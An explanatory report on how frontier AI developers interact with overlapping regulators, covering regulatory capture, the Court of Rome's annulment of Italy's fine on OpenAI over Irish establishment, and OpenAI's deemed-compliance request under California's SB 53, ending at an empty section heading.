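# How dominant AI developers choose among regulators, cooperate with some and stall others

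## Who regulates AI developers and what counts as capture

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, because it held that the case belonged to Ireland's authority. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that the case belonged there because OpenAI had acquired a recognised Irish establishment while the Italian case was under way.

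Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They answer to many authorities, in several countries and at several levels of government, and these authorities differ widely in what they can demand. A developer can sometimes influence which authority decides a matter, what each one sees and how long each one has to wait. Critics tend to call this "regulatory capture". Companies have other explanations, some of them good. They want one rulebook instead of many, they have secrets to protect, and the law gives them rights of defence. Judging between these accounts requires defining some terms and establishing what each party has the power to do.

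### Regulatory capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of capture. Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a firm has much more to gain or lose from the rules for its own market than each member of the public does, so the firm spends money and effort on the rules and the public mostly does not. An industry with enough political power will use the state to control who may enter its market, and the resulting rules will often slow the growth of new firms. On this account, strict licensing can be a symptom of capture, since an established company can afford the cost and a newcomer may not be able to.

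Later scholars widened the idea to cover rules that are too weak or missing. In 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, drew on that work to define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad policy that officials reached without industry influence is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a policy that benefits the public. The outcome can lie in the content of the rules, their enforcement, or the structure of the institutions that apply them. A developer's dealings with several regulators mostly affect enforcement and structure, which get less attention than the content of the rules.

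New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is a test case for this definition. The state amended the law in March 2026, before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. To call this outcome capture, someone would have to show that pressure from developers produced the cut and that the public is worse off for it. The amendment also brought New York's penalties closer to California's, and legislators could have wanted matching rules without any prompting from industry.

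Neither industry support for a law nor industry opposition to it proves much about capture. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both backed the frontier AI law that Illinois passed in 2026, the Daily Herald reported. Under Stigler's theory, an observer would check whether the law creates a barrier to newcomers. But Illinois reserves its heaviest duties for "large" developers. In the California and New York laws it builds on, that category starts at $500 million in annual revenue, so most newcomers fall outside it.

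The two-part definition is weakest where it relies on the phrase "public interest". People who agree that AI rules should prevent harm still disagree about how much weight to give to innovation, competitiveness or privacy, so one person can see capture in an outcome that another finds sensible. Wei and colleagues warn against using the word "capture" too early, and most of the experts they interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time.

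### Forum shopping, selective cooperation and stalling

Forum shopping means choosing the regulator, court or level of government expected to be most favourable when several could decide a matter. The term comes from litigation, where a claimant who could sue in several places picks the court most likely to rule in their favour. The best-known regulatory example is from finance. The insurer AIG bought a small savings and loan association and so came under the US Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency. Regulators can also seek out firms. The same office, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, courted the mortgage lender Countrywide, which then left a stricter supervisor.

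None of that is necessarily illegal. A company has to have its European headquarters somewhere, and it may pick a country for its tax rate, language or supply of engineers. The choice is forum shopping if the company picks a country expecting favorable treatment from its regulator, but outsiders can rarely observe that expectation directly.

Selective cooperation means giving some regulators access, information or commitments while withholding them from others with a comparable interest, or making those others wait. A developer might let one government's testers use a model weeks before release and send another government a written summary afterwards. This too can be lawful, because no general rule requires a company that volunteers something to one regulator to offer it to all of them. It can also be prudent, because a test for help with weapons design may involve classified material that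 only some governments' staff may see. The definition is limited to regulators with a comparable interest because a regulator with no responsibility for a risk has less reason to complain about not receiving evidence on it.

Stalling is the use of procedure, partial answers or legal challenges mainly to postpone a regulator's decision. A company may take the same steps in an honest defence, so its main purpose can be hard to judge. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for cases against model providers under the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. A company facing preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to reply, may ask for an extension if it gives reasons, and has a right to see the file. Using all of these rights is ordinary legal practice. A partial answer is riskier, because the Act allows fines for incomplete or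 misleading information.

The same regulation makes it hard for a company to escape a fine through delay. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose one, and each request for information or model access restarts the five years, up to an outer limit of ten. Time spent on a challenge before the EU's Court of Justice does not count. Ten years is still long enough for a company to release several generations of AI models.

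Any of this conduct can lead to capture. Wei and colleagues list procedural obstruction and information management among the channels of industry influence. But their definition of capture requires both influence and harm to the public. The conduct shows at most influence, so the harm needs separate evidence.

### The authorities and their powers

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Providers of these models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act.

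The text of the Act, in the edition that the European Commission keeps online, arranges the powers in steps. *Article 91* covers requests for documents and information, each of which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Where the answers fall short, or where the office suspects a risk on the scale of the whole Union, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself and allows the Commission to request access, including to source code. The Commission can then ask the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under *Article 93*. Fines under *Article 101* run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a company that ignores a request for information or refuses access. (Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower ceiling of 1% for such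 refusals, but Article 101 contains no lower tier.)

Under the Commission's July 2026 procedural rules, access to a model may extend to its weights (its numerical parameters) and to every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission may require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on an initial finding of infringement.

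Enforcement is likely to be gentler in practice for a while. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool and reserves the formal powers for when these are not enough. Christoph says the office has too few staff for its mandate, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

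Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, which enforces a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its turnover and stop a service from handling personal data. Italy's authority did the latter in March 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, thought the order hasty and thinly reasoned, but it took effect. If a company has an establishment in the EU, the "one-stop-shop" rule puts one country's authority, the lead authority, in charge of its cross-border processing.

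Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but three US states have passed their own. California's has applied since January 2026, and it is the only one in force until New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law will at first impose only a disclosure requirement and duties concerning whistleblowers. Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That duty and the requirement that large developers have a safety framework start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

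A developer may report to one body and be punished by another. In New York, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will oversee the state's AI safety law and receive the safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also write rules. Only the attorney general can seek penalties in New York, California and Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Members of the public cannot sue under the New York and Illinois laws. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

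The US federal government uses both voluntary agreements and binding orders. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and an executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework for such access. On 12 June, the government also issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, so a developer that declines a CAISI test is refusing a department that can cut off much of its market. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models that developers agree to provide, and has no power to fine them.

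| Authority | What it can demand | What it can fine or block | May the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (European Commission) | Documents, information, access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | No. Refusal is itself a ground for a fine |
| National data protection authorities in the EU | Information about personal data and changes to how the company handles it | Up to 4% of turnover; a halt to data processing | No, but the company can argue that another country's authority has the lead |
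| California, through its attorney general | A published safety framework, transparency reports, reports of serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, through a financial services office and the attorney general | Much the same as California, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not once the law is in force |
| Illinois, through its attorney general | Disclosures to the state and whistleblower channels from January 2027; a safety framework and a yearly independent audit from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not once each duty is in force |
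| US Commerce Department | Compliance with export controls | Foreign access to a model; penalties under export law | No |
| CAISI | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Nothing | Yes |
| UK AISI | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Nothing | Yes |

The maximum penalties differ by more than the table may suggest. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, New York's penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the AI Act's 3% ceiling at more than €9 billion. On financial grounds alone, a company that had to disappoint one authority would easily choose New York's.

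### Why overlapping authority creates choices

ChatGPT falls under several of these regimes at once. The AI Office can regulate it because it runs on a general-purpose model, and data protection authorities can because it handles personal data. In August 2026 the Commission also placed it among the large services that carry extra duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet those duties, and fines under that law can reach 6% of turnover.

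A single kind of harm can likewise fall under two laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened a Digital Services Act investigation into X after sexually explicit manipulated images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate such images without consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

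According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. A company can therefore dispute whether a problem lies in the model or in the product built on it, and so which regulator is responsible. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) expect such disputes to become harder to resolve with AI agents, which act over long stretches with little supervision, and warn that the disputes could slow intervention.

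AI companies can also choose where to establish themselves. ADVANT Nctm advises them to treat the country of establishment, and the speed of getting it recognised, as "a strategic lever for risk management". A company without an EU establishment faces each national authority separately. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that Italy's authority fined the US operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026, partly because it was late in naming an EU representative.

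Developers can also choose whether to accept some regulatory arrangements. Those that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code, while those that don't sign can expect more requests for information. The three US state laws contain a similar option, though so far there is little to opt into. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer may choose to follow a federal standard in place of certain state duties if the state has recognised the standard as at least equivalent. The state then treats compliance with the federal standard as compliance with its own law, which is known as deemed compliance. A developer that makes this choice and fails to meet the federal standard violates state law, so it remains subject to state enforcement.

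Overlapping jurisdiction also limits a developer's choices. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are, so a developer cannot escape the AI Office by moving from Dublin to Paris or California. A commitment that settles a matter with one regulator does not bind another that enforces a different law. Authorities looking at the same product can also compare the information they have received, if their confidentiality rules allow it. A developer's freedom to choose therefore depends on the particular matter, so an assessor does better to start from a specific decision than from the company's general reputation.

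### The questions to ask, in order

1. Which authority had the power to decide this matter when the conduct occurred, and which has it now?
2. If the power moved, or if someone tried to move it, what part did the company play, and what other reasons did it have?
3. What did the company give to each authority, and when? Did the ones that received less have a comparable interest and a legal right to ask?
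4. How long did the decision take, and how much of that time came from the company's own steps rather than from a short-staffed regulator or a slow court?
5. What did the public lose in enforcement: a fine, a correction to the product, or only time?
6. Was the outcome against the public interest, and did industry influence produce it? The word "capture" needs a yes to both.
7. Which change to the rules would have left the company less room, and what would that change have cost in fairness, security or speed?

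## Finding which regulator has authority and how a developer can change it

To find out which European authority can decide a privacy case against an AI developer, an assessor first needs to know whether the company has an establishment in the EU and, if so, when it gained one. OpenAI gained a recognised establishment in February 2024, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already been investigating ChatGPT for almost a year. The Garante later fined OpenAI, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine.

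### How the GDPR assigns a case

The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT only when people in the EU discovered the service and started using it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI, rejected this argument on the grounds that a free online service open to the whole world was offered to people in the EU from its launch on 30 November 2022. It also noted that OpenAI and its lawyers had begun work on a GDPR assessment by 11 January 2023.

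Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each national authority by default exercises its powers on its own territory, so a company with no EU establishment has to deal with all of them. In March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. OpenAI reported the breach within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, but only to the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission. It later explained that it had expected the Irish authority to pass the report on. The Garante held that OpenAI should have told the national authority in every country with affected users, including Italy, which had 440.

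Once a company has an EU establishment, Article 56 overrides the default for "cross-border processing". Processing is cross-border if it takes place in the context of the company's establishments in several member states, or in the context of a single EU establishment but substantially affects people in more than one member state. Under this one-stop-shop rule, the lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main or only establishment. It must send the other authorities a draft decision, and they can raise reasoned objections to it.

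An authority that is not the lead can act in three situations. Under Article 56(2), it can handle a matter that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects people only there. Under Article 66, it can take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can also act if the lead authority decides not to handle the case. The Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) considered each exception and found that none covered OpenAI's fine. ChatGPT had users across the EU, and a €15 million penalty for past conduct is not a provisional measure.

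### The dates in the OpenAI case

The two sides agreed on the dates and disputed what followed from them.

| Date | Event | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with no EU establishment | Every national authority, on its own territory |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug exposes some users' data | No change |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates OpenAI Ireland | No change; the US company still provides ChatGPT |
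| 30 March 2023 | The Garante restricts ChatGPT in Italy by emergency order | Italy, for Italy |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings | Italy, for Italy |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises OpenAI Ireland as an establishment | Ireland becomes the lead authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month information campaign | In dispute |
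| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine, on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount | In dispute |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the whole order | Ireland, since 15 February 2024 |

According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, an establishment under the GDPR requires real activity through stable arrangements, not just incorporation under company law. OpenAI Ireland existed as a company for nearly eleven months before the Irish authority recognised it, so the company register alone does not show when that happened. OpenAI Ireland became the provider of ChatGPT for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only on 15 February 2024.

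The Garante knew about the change long before it issued the fine. OpenAI's written defence of 11 March 2024 already described the Irish authority as its lead authority, at least for questions about the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. But the formal Italian proceedings had been open for only 20 days when recognition came on 15 February. Under the court's view of the law, the Garante could have kept the case only by opening those proceedings much earlier and finishing them before that date.

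### The dispute over completed infringements

The GDPR has no provision for a company that acquires its first EU establishment while a case is pending. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, addressed this gap in its *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), requested by the French and Swedish authorities. Under the opinion, the role of lead authority can move until there is a final decision. A company that creates an establishment during a case benefits from the one-stop-shop, and every pending proceeding goes to the new lead authority.

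The Garante accepted the opinion but read it narrowly. In describing the opinion's scope, the Board wrote that the questions "mainly relate to" continuing infringements (an act or omission that lasts for some time) or continuous ones (several similar acts over a period). The Garante concluded that only cases about infringements still under way have to move to the new lead authority. Cases about infringements completed before 15 February 2024 would stay with whichever authority was competent when they happened.

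It divided the case accordingly. It kept the failure to report the breach, which it treated as complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72 hours ran out. It also kept the failure to identify a legal basis for training before launch, the gaps in the privacy policy and the lack of age checks, and treated all three as complete on launch day. It sent Ireland the question of whether OpenAI's later legal basis, "legitimate interest", was valid.

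Some of these labels are doubtful. The label for the breach report is sound, because the duty had a deadline and the deadline passed. The label for the age checks is harder to justify. By the Garante's own findings, ChatGPT had none from its launch until at least 30 March 2023, and an omission that lasts for months fits the Board's definition of a continuing infringement. The Garante could fairly say that the omission had ended before Ireland became the lead authority, but that does not mean it was over on the first day. OpenAI used this weakness in its second ground of appeal, arguing that the infringements, as the Garante itself described them, were continuing.

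The Tribunale di Roma rejected the Garante's distinction between continuing and other infringements. It treated the Board's opinion as authoritative but non-binding guidance. The court read "mainly" to mean that the Board was not limiting its opinion to continuing infringements, only observing that a long-running infringement is more likely to overlap with a change of establishment. The court also objected that if competence depended on the type of infringement, a judge would have to study the merits to find out who was allowed to decide them, and a single case could be split between authorities, as this one had been. Whether an authority has issued a final decision is much easier to establish.

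The Garante had also relied on the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The court answered that the law had not changed between 2022 and 2024, only the fact of whether OpenAI had an establishment in the EU. In support, it noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

That last point is weaker than the court suggested. The Board's ChatGPT taskforce reported in May 2024, and according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a footnote in its report recommended transferring pending proceedings for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". This is close to the Garante's distinction, and the court did not discuss it. The other authorities may have transferred their files because they thought the conduct was still going on. The judge considered the questions new enough to make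 each side bear its own costs.

### Whether Ireland can judge the launch

Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) contains the most serious objection to the ruling. Theodore Christakis is a law professor in Grenoble and Giulio Monga is an Italian data protection lawyer. They point out that the court explained how Italy lost its power but not how Ireland gained any over conduct that had ended before the Irish establishment existed. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment, so they doubt that it covers earlier conduct. If they are right, nobody may now be able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Christakis questioned in the Cross-Border Data Forum article whether the fine was proportionate, so he is not simply defending it.

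The wording of the GDPR gives them some support. Article 56 concerns cross-border processing, which under every version of the definition requires an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had none in March 2023, so strictly speaking ChatGPT's processing was not yet cross-border, no matter how many countries it affected. The EDPB reasoned similarly that when a company's EU establishment disappears, the processing stops being cross-border and each authority concerned regains full jurisdiction.

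On the other hand, the Board clearly expected transferred cases to continue. Its opinion covers proceedings that began when the company had no EU establishment, and such proceedings will always concern at least some conduct from before the move. Under the opinion, the new lead authority will continue them and may use evidence that other authorities have gathered. The Board listed a lower risk that no authority would regard itself as the lead among the advantages of its rule. ADVANT Nctm presumes that Ireland will now take up the merits. However, an opinion cannot create a power that the GDPR withholds. The Board was also thinking mainly of infringements that continue after the move, which the new lead authority has power over in any case.

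It seems to me that the gap depends on combining two answers that do not fit together.

If Article 56 covers conduct from before the developer had an establishment in Ireland, Ireland can decide the case. If it does not, Article 55 should have left the completed infringements with Italy, and the Court of Rome was wrong. Neither country's courts bind the other's, so an Italian court could adopt the first reading and an Irish court the second. Neither regulator could then act on those infringements, except that Ireland would keep its ordinary Article 55 power over what happened to users in Ireland. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the point for both countries.

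OpenAI argued in Rome that only the Irish authority had jurisdiction. If it later accepts that authority's power over the launch period, its argument in Rome will look like a request for a single regulator. If it instead argues that the Irish authority cannot act on conduct from before February 2024, its position in Rome will look more like an attempt to avoid regulation of that conduct.

Ireland has handled at least one complaint that arose before it recognised the establishment, which gives a little evidence of how it treats older matters. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI for their personal data in June 2023, disliked the answer and complained to the Dutch authority that October. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland in April 2024. The Irish authority wrote to OpenAI in September, OpenAI supplied the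 data and some explanations, and the authority closed the matter in May 2025. But a failure to answer a request for data arguably continues until the company answers, and the complaint was settled without anyone testing the authority's powers. A missed deadline for reporting a breach would be a much better test.

### The DeepSeek hypothetical

To show how far the ruling could reach, Christakis and Monga use the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and is under parallel investigation by a dozen European authorities. The Garante (2026), reporting on its work in 2025, lists an early 2025 decision limiting how the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek handle Italian users' data. If DeepSeek set up an EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that fine would be invalid under the Court of Rome's reasoning, as would every other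 fine still pending. Yet the new lead authority might have no power over conduct that had already ended in other countries.

The hypothetical follows from the ruling, but the manoeuvre would be harder for DeepSeek than it sounds. The EDPB foresaw "forum shopping or forum 'hopping'" and requires the establishment to be real and lasting, which the company has to prove and the authorities are supposed to check. On 13 February 2024, two days before Ireland recognised OpenAI's establishment, the Board adopted a further opinion on main establishment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*, a company's central administration in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to have those decisions carried out. The National Law Review adds that an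 authority must share its assessment with the other authorities concerned so that they can reach a consensus.

A small office in Dublin that takes instructions from China should fail that test. But a company with only one EU office might argue that an easier test applies to it, because the 2024 opinion deals with "main" establishments and the Court of Rome classed OpenAI Ireland as a "single" one.

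Some enforcement would also survive the move. A decision that was already final would stand, and under the 2019 opinion earlier steps keep their legal basis. The new lead authority could pursue any infringement that continued, and this may matter most for a chatbot that is still collecting data. But the authorities could lose the power to penalise conduct that had ended, which would greatly benefit a company that grew quickly in its first months and fixed its practices afterwards. This also gives national authorities a reason to hurry, because a fine stands only if it is issued before recognition.

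### The case for the rule and for an ordinary motive

There are good reasons for the rule. In the spring of 2023, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations into ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of that year and had to answer many authorities within a very short time. On the Garante's reading, each authority could still have fined OpenAI years later for the effects of the same launch on its own residents, and the general requirement of proportionality would have been the main limit on the total. A single lead authority can look at the conduct as a whole and issue one decision, and the others can object to the draft. The EDPB also argued that an authority can enforce its decisions when the company has an establishment on its territory.

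The drawback is that the company gets some control over timing, because it decides when to build up its European office. A national authority cannot know in advance whether it will finish its work before then.

OpenAI told the Garante that it was already setting up its Irish subsidiary when it discovered the breach. It reported the breach to the Irish regulator the day before the subsidiary existed, which fits a plan already under way but would also fit a preference for that regulator. The subsidiary was incorporated six days before the Garante's emergency order, so it cannot have been a response to that order. Dublin was also a common choice. PPC Land lists Meta, Google, Apple, LinkedIn and TikTok among the companies with European headquarters there, and says Ireland's corporate tax attracted them. Regulators may have encouraged the move through their 2023 investigations, which the Cross-Border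 Data Forum says added to the pressure on AI companies to establish themselves in Europe.

Recognition is harder to explain away because it came during the Italian case. By February 2024 OpenAI had good reason to want a single lead authority, and critics consider Ireland's lenient. But this does not establish when or why OpenAI chose the February date. If it had told users or the Irish authority about the switch before 26 January 2024, the switch was not a reaction to the formal proceedings, though it could still have been a reaction to the investigation that preceded them.

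An assessor can therefore report as fact that OpenAI's new establishment moved the case to Ireland and that Italy lost its fine as a result. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether OpenAI was also forum shopping.

### Appeal, referral and an Irish inquiry

The judgment comes from a single first-instance judge. In March 2026 the Garante could not yet assess whether to appeal because it had not seen the court's reasons. The reasons became public on 28 May. In June PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, and no appeal appears to have been reported since.

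The Court of Rome decided the question without referring it to the EU's Court of Justice. Christakis and Monga consider the law unsettled enough to justify a referral. The Court of Cassation could make one if the case reached it, and so could a court in another member state that faced the same question.

The Irish authority asked OpenAI about the breach on 13 April 2023 and received an answer two weeks later. The Garante used its November 2024 order to send the Irish authority the question about legitimate interest. Neither step is a formal inquiry into the launch, so an assessor should ask the Irish authority whether it has opened one and, if so, which period the inquiry covers.

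### Records to collect

1. The start and end date of each alleged infringement, along with any legal deadline that the company missed. A case may contain both finished and continuing infringements.
2. The company register entry for the EU subsidiary, and the successive terms of service and privacy policies. These give the date on which the subsidiary took over the service from the foreign parent.
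3. The letter recognising the establishment, the company's request for it, and the assessment that the lead authority shared with the others.
4. Evidence of who makes decisions about personal data, such as board minutes, job descriptions and the location of the data protection officer.
5. Each authority's first letter to the company, its notice of formal proceedings and its final decision, all with dates.
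6. A list of what each authority transferred to the lead authority, what it kept and what the lead authority then did with the file.
7. The company's arguments about competence in every country. An assessor should look for a company that calls one authority the only competent one and then disputes that authority's power too.
8. Leases, job advertisements and public announcements from before the investigation began, which can support or undermine an ordinary business motive.
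9. Court registry entries for any appeal or referral, with the date of the search.

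## Following attempts to replace state rules with federal or voluntary ones

OpenAI changed its European privacy regulator by establishing itself in Ireland. It could not have left California's jurisdiction over frontier AI in the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of where the company has its offices. California would lose its authority only if its law were changed, struck down in court or overridden by another law.

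Congress can override, or preempt, a state law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) explains that Congress can list the state rules it wants to displace and exempt others, and that courts can also find that a state rule conflicts with a federal statute. The president and federal agencies cannot repeal a state law, but they can sue the state or withhold money from it. Developers can sue too. A state can also agree to treat compliance with another authority's rules as compliance with its own, which is called deemed compliance.

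If a court strikes down a state law, nothing takes its place. Preemption and deemed compliance may leave a developer with stricter duties, weaker ones or none, depending on how they are written. An assessor should therefore ask what duties the developer would still have and who could enforce them.

### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI asked California to deem frontier developers compliant with state requirements if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's code of practice, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as CAISI. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 11 August 2025. The letter did not name SB 53, which was then before the legislature, or limit the request to particular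 duties.

OpenAI was well placed to benefit. It had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and had committed to CAISI evaluations of its models' "national security-related capabilities".

The table below compares SB 53, as the governor signed it that September, with the two alternatives. The column on the code draws on CSIS's comparison of six state bills with the code and two sets of voluntary commitments. The column on CAISI is based on OpenAI's own description.

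| Duty | SB 53 | EU code of practice | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must write, publish and follow one, and review it every year | Signatories must write one and keep it up to date | None described |
| Risk assessment | Large developers must publish a summary with each new model and send the state regular summaries on in-house use | Signatories must assess and reduce risks, including risks to society such as large-scale manipulation | Government tests of national security capabilities |
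| Outside evaluation | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used it | Mandatory, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or no suitable expert is available | The tests themselves, on national security only |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm | None described |
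| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; large developers must provide an anonymous channel; covered employees can sue | Basic measures, listed as examples; a separate EU directive adds protection | None described |
| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | The European Commission, through the AI Act | Nobody; the agreement is voluntary |

The code would have been a fairly demanding substitute. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law. SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, while the code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is hurt.

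California would mainly have given up enforcement. Its attorney general cannot enforce a European code, and the Commission polices the EU market. SB 53 also took effect seven months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. During those months, a developer could have satisfied California by signing the code, and no authority could have punished it for breaking the code.

Read literally, the letter's proposal also meant that a developer that signed the code and then ignored it would still have complied with California law. OpenAI may have expected legislators to require developers to follow the code, but it did not propose this.

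A CAISI agreement would have replaced much less. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, a critic, points out in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that CAISI's tests may involve classified information, that nobody has to publish the results, and that California could not enforce the agreements. A developer with only such an agreement would have had no state duty to publish a safety framework, report an incident or protect a whistleblower.

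Lehane's best argument was that national bodies can run tests that states cannot, because the tests need sensitive information and national security specialists. Even nomadsvagabonds accepts part of this. But SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, which a state office can receive without classified knowledge, and it does not require California to test anything. The version pending in August 2025 would have added independent audits from 2030, which also would not have depended on the state's ability to test models.

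The same post distinguishes harmonisation, where authorities align their definitions and paperwork but each can still enforce its own rules, from substitution, where one authority's rules replace another's. OpenAI called its proposal harmonisation, but it asked for substitution. The post also calls substitution "regulatory capture", which is premature for this letter because capture requires an outcome and California did not grant the request. Several lines that the post presents as quotations from the letter are not in it, so researchers should quote the original.

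### What the states accepted instead

Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter. The law does contain a form of deemed compliance, but only for reporting critical safety incidents, and it works in steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
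2. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard declares this to the office. From then on, California judges its incident reporting by that standard.
3. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

This clause differs from OpenAI's proposal on nearly every point that affects enforcement. The state decides what counts as equivalent, the developer has to follow the standard as well as sign it, and the attorney general can still sue. A European code cannot qualify. Because guidance can qualify, the clause could make a voluntary federal document binding on any developer that opts in. The state could still lose some information, because the federal standard does not have to require developers to send incident reports to California.

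New York's clause is also limited to incident reporting, according to Morrison Foerster. Illinois allows federal standards to replace its safety framework and audit duties too. The firm adds that the clauses may protect the state laws in court, since a law that already accepts federal standards is less likely to conflict with them.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a CAISI agreement counts as a contract and forbids publishing certain test results, a developer could presumably leave those results out of its public report, but its other duties under the law would remain.

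Opponents of the bill did win substantive changes. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill had dropped the independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covered. The committee attributed these changes to "opposition concerns", but not to any one company. OpenAI's letter had asked for relief for smaller developers, which the higher threshold partly provides. CSIS describes a similar change in New York, where the final text omitted a requirement for outside evaluation that had met fierce opposition.

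### Federal attempts to override state laws

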